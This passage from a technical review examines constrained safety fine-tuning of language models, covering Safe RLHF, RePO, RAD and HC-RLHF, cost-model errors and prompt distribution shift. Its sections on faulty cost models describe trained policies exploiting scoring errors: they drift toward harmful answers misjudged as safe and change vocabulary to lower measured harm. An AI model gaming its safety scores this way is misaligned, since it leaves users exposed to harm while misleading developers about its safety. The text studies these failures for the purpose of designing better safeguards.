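In RePO's tests on Alpaca-7B, the cost model rated 96.1% of answers as safe, up from 90.6% with Safe RLHF, and the average helpfulness score was also higher. With the Llama model, the share rated safe rose from 76.7% to 91.5%.

However, no policy can have an average violation below zero, so Slater's condition fails and the usual theory of multipliers doesn't apply. RePO's penalty weight can only rise, up to a cap that the developer sets. Once it reaches the cap, the method is a weighted sum with a fixed weight on violations, which a developer could have set by hand. Part of the benefit therefore comes from changing the score rather than from using a constraint.

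Entesari and Fazlyab limit how many safe example answers may fail during supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns from example answers. An answer fails if its log-probability falls more than 0.1 below its value under the reference model, and at most 5% of these answers may fail.

An exact count jumps from 0 to 1 at the limit, which gives training no slope to follow, so they replace it with a ramp that is never lower than the count. With their settings, the constraint becomes

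$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max(10\,\Delta_i,\,0)\le 0.05$$

where $\Delta_i$ is the loss of log-probability on example $i$. In effect, this is again an average that counts only deteriorations. The method changes the training step only when the step would break this constraint, so it has no multiplier that must adapt over time. Entesari and Fazlyab report that it outperformed seven other defences on three tasks in which half of the training examples were harmful.

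The permitted share of harmful answers has to be smaller than the share of dangerous prompts. If dangerous prompts make up 3% of the data, a 5% limit lets the policy fail on all of them. *Every Sample Counts* adds that a limit on the share treats slight and severe failures alike.

*Every Sample Counts* gives each training example its own limit and its own multiplier. The multiplier rises only while that example breaks its limit, so it can be high on a difficult prompt and zero on an easy one. The researchers used small models to compare this method with a single adaptive multiplier and a fixed penalty. Each figure below is the average constraint value over the worst 5% of test examples, so lower is better.

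| Task | Fixed penalty | One adaptive multiplier | One multiplier per example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking search results | 105 | 120 | 2.4 |
| Choosing when to call a tool | 16 | 18 | 9.4 |
| Refusing unsafe requests | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.09 |

In the ranking task, the researchers also tried tighter average limits and larger fixed penalties, but neither reduced the largest violations much. This is direct evidence that hand-set weights have the same problem, and that a developer can't fix it just by choosing a stricter limit or a larger penalty.

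On held-out harmful prompts, the model trained with a separate multiplier for each example refused every time, and its win rate on ordinary instructions fell by 5%. With an average constraint or the baseline methods, reaching the same refusal rate lowered the win rate by 9%. However, the safety constraint requires a high probability of a given refusal, so it suits requests that a model should refuse outright and doesn't reward a careful, partly helpful answer. Each multiplier also changes only when training returns to its example, so it gets three updates in a run with three passes through the data.

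A neural network could instead predict the multiplier from the prompt. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, study such networks for control problems such as driving. They argue that a single multiplier makes a policy too cautious in safe situations and not cautious enough in dangerous ones. But multiplier networks tend to oscillate severely, because an overshoot in the multiplier for one situation spreads to similar ones. To counter this, Zhang and colleagues add a quadratic penalty, which responds immediately to a violation, and train the network towards a calculated target instead of by gradient ascent. For a language model, the network would have to recognise dangerous prompts, and any it failed to recognise would get too small a penalty.

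### Limits on the whole cost distribution

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average over the worst share of outcomes. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that risk-averse RLHF optimises CVaR instead of the average over all answers. The developer has to choose the share, which affects whether a policy passes. In the table of limits, the example policy fails when the limit covers the worst 10% of answers and passes when it covers the worst 60%.

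Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, compare the policy's entire range of costs with the reference model's. Their method, Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), sorts each model's costs from lowest to highest and compares them at the same rank, such as the 50th or 90th percentile. Ideally the new policy would be no worse at any rank, a condition called first-order stochastic dominance. The constraint used in training is

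$$\int_0^1 w(q)\,\max\big(Q_{\text{ref}}(q)-Q_\pi(q),\,0\big)\,dq \;\ge\; \kappa$$

Here $Q(q)$ is the cost at rank $q$, $w(q)$ is the weight on that rank, and κ is the required improvement. Weighting all ranks equally gives a constraint close to one on the average cost, while putting all the weight on the highest costs gives a CVaR constraint. A multiplier enforces the constraint, as in Safe RLHF.

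The formula adds up improvements but doesn't subtract deteriorations. Suppose κ is 10, as in the experiments, and all ranks count equally. If the lower 90% of costs fall by 12 and the top 10% rise by 5, the total improvement is 10.8, so the policy meets the constraint although its worst answers have become worse. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that the measure alone doesn't prove dominance, but say deteriorations typically shrink towards zero as training converges. The CVaR version would reject this policy if applied only to the top 10% of costs.

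The experiment used a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, with three random seeds per method. The cost model rated 97% of the CVaR version's answers as safe, compared with 93% of Safe RLHF's and 92% of the equal-weight version's. The CVaR version had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF but a lower cost among its worst answers. A developer who compared only their average costs would have picked Safe RLHF, even though more of its answers were rated unsafe. The gain in safety came with some loss of helpfulness, since the CVaR version won fewer comparisons on the helpfulness score. The same cost model was also used in training, so these figures don't show whether people would find the answers safer.

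RAD compares answers by cost rank rather than by prompt, so the worst answers before and after training may belong to different prompts. A prompt that used to get a safe answer can start to get a harmful one if the answer to another prompt improves enough. RAD also uses hand-set weights, $w(q)$, but applies them to parts of the cost distribution instead of to different scores.

### A limit measured on a sample

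Developers estimate average cost from a sample, so a policy that seems to meet the threshold may have a true average above it.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* introduces HC-RLHF, which adds a safety margin in training and a final test:

1. The developer splits the prompts into a training set and a test set.
2. Training maximises helpfulness while keeping the average cost plus a margin below the threshold. The margin grows with the spread of the costs and shrinks with larger samples.
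3. The trained policy answers the test prompts, and the cost model scores the answers.
4. The developer calculates an upper bound on the true average cost and accepts the policy only if the bound is within the limit. Otherwise the method returns "No Solution Found".

For $m$ test answers with average cost $\bar c$ and standard deviation $s$, the bound is

$$U=\bar c+t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt m}$$

where $t$ depends on the chosen confidence. For 90% confidence and a large sample, it is about 1.28. With 4,000 answers and a standard deviation of 5, the policy passes a limit of 0 if its measured average is −0.10 or lower.

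The margin in training is much wider, at about 2.5 points for a hypothetical batch of 128 answers with the paper's recommended settings. HC-RLHF therefore trains toward a much lower average than Safe RLHF at the same threshold, which could explain much of its better safety record. A fairer comparison would give Safe RLHF a threshold of −2.5.

In 30 trials with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and a permitted failure rate of 10%, HC-RLHF never returned a policy that violated the constraint. With no failures in 30 independent trials, the true failure rate could be as high as 9.5% at 95% confidence, so the result only just supports the promised 10%. Every policy also passed the final test, so the experiment doesn't show how well the test catches unsafe ones. In a second experiment, with one trial at each of five thresholds, HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF met 0, −4 and −7 but missed −9 and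 −12.

The theorem guarantees that at most 10% of all runs will return a policy above the limit, but not that 90% of the returned policies will be within it. If 90 of 100 runs produced a slightly unsafe policy, nine of those policies might pass the test by luck. If the other ten runs produced safe policies and all passed, nearly half of the returned policies would be unsafe. Repeated attempts also weaken the test. A developer who tested ten such unsafe policies on fresh samples would have a 65% chance of seeing at least one pass.

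HC-RLHF also limits only the average cost. The policy that answers every dangerous prompt harmfully would easily pass a test with 1,000 prompts, because the upper bound on its average cost would be about −0.65.

Counting harmful answers avoids this problem. If a developer tests 1,000 independently drawn prompts and finds no harmful answers, they can be 95% confident that the true rate for prompts of that kind is below about 0.3%. But if only ten of the 1,000 prompts were dangerous, the rate of harmful answers to dangerous prompts could still be as high as 26%, so developers need a large enough sample from each group of prompts they care about.

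Rare failures are hard to correct as well as to detect. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) points out that ordinary reinforcement learning samples from the model, which may seldom produce the answers that most need a penalty. The paper's method samples bad answers more often so that training has more of them to correct.

Training with hand-set weights has the same sampling gap, and the same test closes it, because the test doesn't depend on how the developer found the weight. In constrained training, sampling noise also moves the multiplier, whereas a hand-set weight stays fixed.

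### A cost model that makes mistakes

A larger sample gives a better estimate of the cost model's average score, but it doesn't correct the cost model's errors. Training makes those errors matter more, because it most favours helpful answers that the cost model wrongly scores as safe.

Suppose a prompt has three kinds of answer and the cost model misjudges 1% of the harmful ones. The table uses a weight of 1 on harm and the exact formula for the best policy.

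| Answer | Helpfulness | Measured harm | True harm | Before training | After, β = 1 | After, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 1 | −1 | −1 | 50% | 89% | almost 0% |
| Harmful, scored correctly | 3 | 4 | 4 | 49.5% | 4.4% | almost 0% |
| Harmful, scored as safe | 3 | −1 | 4 | 0.5% | 6.6% | almost 100% |

With the stronger KL penalty, harmful answers become much rarer overall, but misjudged ones become 13 times as common. With the weaker penalty, almost every answer is a misjudged harmful one, so measured average harm is −1 while true average harm is 4.

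A threshold of 0 would make this worse. Since measured harm is below the limit, a constrained method would lower the multiplier, to about 0.12 with the weaker KL penalty. One answer in five would then be openly harmful, and the misjudged answers would offset their measured harm. A faulty score also affects hand-set weights, but the constrained method uses that score to set the strength of the penalty as well.

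The Safe RLHF cost model raises false alarms over trigger words, and Pandit and colleagues warn that it can also miss harmful answers that avoid those words. A policy could then lower its measured cost just by changing its vocabulary while giving the same information.

Unfamiliar answers are another source of error. The reward model that Dai, Chen and colleagues tested often misjudged them, and the policy produced more and more of them as training went on. They tested a general reward model, but a cost model learns from comparisons in much the same way.

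Evidence on safety scores themselves is less direct. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* used both the cost model and GPT-4 to judge safety, but on partly different prompts.

| Model | Safe according to the cost model | Safe according to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B before training | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Safe RLHF | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| RePO | 96.1% | 72.0% |

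The gap between the judges is 39 points for Safe RLHF, up from 20 before training. Overoptimisation would widen the gap, but so would harder prompts in GPT-4's test. RePO, trained against the same cost model, has a gap of 24 points, so the widening isn't inevitable.

*Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps* (2026) reports that GPT-4 judged about 90% of the answers whose safety score was above the chosen threshold to be safe. The paper presents this as support for using a threshold, but GPT-4 did not judge the other 10% or so to be safe, even though they also met it.

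### Several judges and cautious scores

One remedy is to train several cost models and use the highest cost any of them gives. Suppose each of five models misses 10% of harmful answers. All five will miss the same one only once in 100,000 harmful answers if their errors are independent, but still 10% of the time if they learned the same mistake from the same data. Dai, Chen and colleagues warn that ensembles can make consistent errors on unfamiliar answers, which is where training is most likely to exploit them.

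Using the highest cost also produces more false alarms. If each of the five models wrongly flags 5% of safe answers and the errors are independent, 23% of safe answers will get at least one flag. Training would then discourage many good answers, and the developer might have to loosen the threshold.

Dai, Chen and colleagues instead try to keep the policy to familiar answers. Their method, behaviour-supported policy optimisation, predicts which next tokens could occur in the reward model's training data. It gives every other token the lowest possible value and, in theory, leaves the values of familiar tokens unchanged. They report that it prevented overoptimisation better than the methods they compared it with. A safety version could treat unfamiliar answers as having the highest possible cost. The policy would then have trouble learning a better way to refuse, since that would be unfamiliar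 too.

HC-RLHF's margin accounts for sampling error but not for the cost model's mistakes. With enough test answers, the margin shrinks almost to zero even if the cost model is badly wrong. Human labels on a sample of the final policy's answers are a more direct check. The answers have to come from the final policy because the cost model's accuracy before training is a poor guide to its accuracy on the answers that training has made common.

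### Prompts that change after training

All these limits and tests apply to a particular set of prompts. If dangerous prompts rise from 10% to 20% in the two-group example, the same policy's average cost rises from −0.8 to 0.4, which breaks the limit. The policy reaches the limit when one prompt in six is dangerous.

HC-RLHF's guarantee assumes that prompts in use come from the same distribution as the training and testing prompts. The paper notes that language changes, harmful requests can become more common, and users may rephrase requests to avoid detection. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* has the same weakness, because its multiplier comes from a small set of calibration prompts. It suggests bootstrapping (resampling the data) to make the estimate more robust. Resampling can show how much the multiplier depends on chance, but it can't add kinds of prompts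 that the set lacks.

Separate constraints for dangerous and harmless prompts protect against a change in the mixture of the two. If average cost is at most 0 on each type, it is at most 0 on any mixture. Separate constraints don't protect against a new kind of dangerous prompt on which the policy behaves differently.

Attacking the model between rounds of training, as Dai and colleagues did, can uncover some of the prompts that lead to harmful answers. They held back 10% of the prompts from each attack phase to test whether the model generalises to similar attacks, but people may later invent different ones. Someone who wants a harmful answer can also keep trying. If each attempt has a 0.3% chance of success, 200 independent attempts have a 45% chance of at least one success.

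Chittepu and colleagues tested their models on HarmBench, a benchmark of adversarial prompts not used in training, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Safe RLHF gave the less harmful answer in 68% of comparisons with the starting model and lost 12%, so its training carried over to new prompts to some extent. Against Safe RLHF, the CVaR version of RAD won 29% and lost 25%, a difference well within the variation between seeds. A version that weighted higher costs gradually more heavily won 28% and lost 20%, which is a clearer advantage, but about half the comparisons were still ties.

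Hand-set weights have the same gap once the model is in use, because neither method updates the policy when prompts change. With a fixed weight, the theoretical best answer to a prompt depends only on that prompt's scores, but with constrained optimisation it also depends on the other training prompts, because they affect the multiplier. If dangerous prompts made up 30% of training in the two-group example, the multiplier would rise from 0 to 0.2, and the best policy that meets the constraint would still answer 64% of dangerous prompts harmfully. With a hand-set weight of 0.5, the best policy would refuse every dangerous prompt under either mixture.
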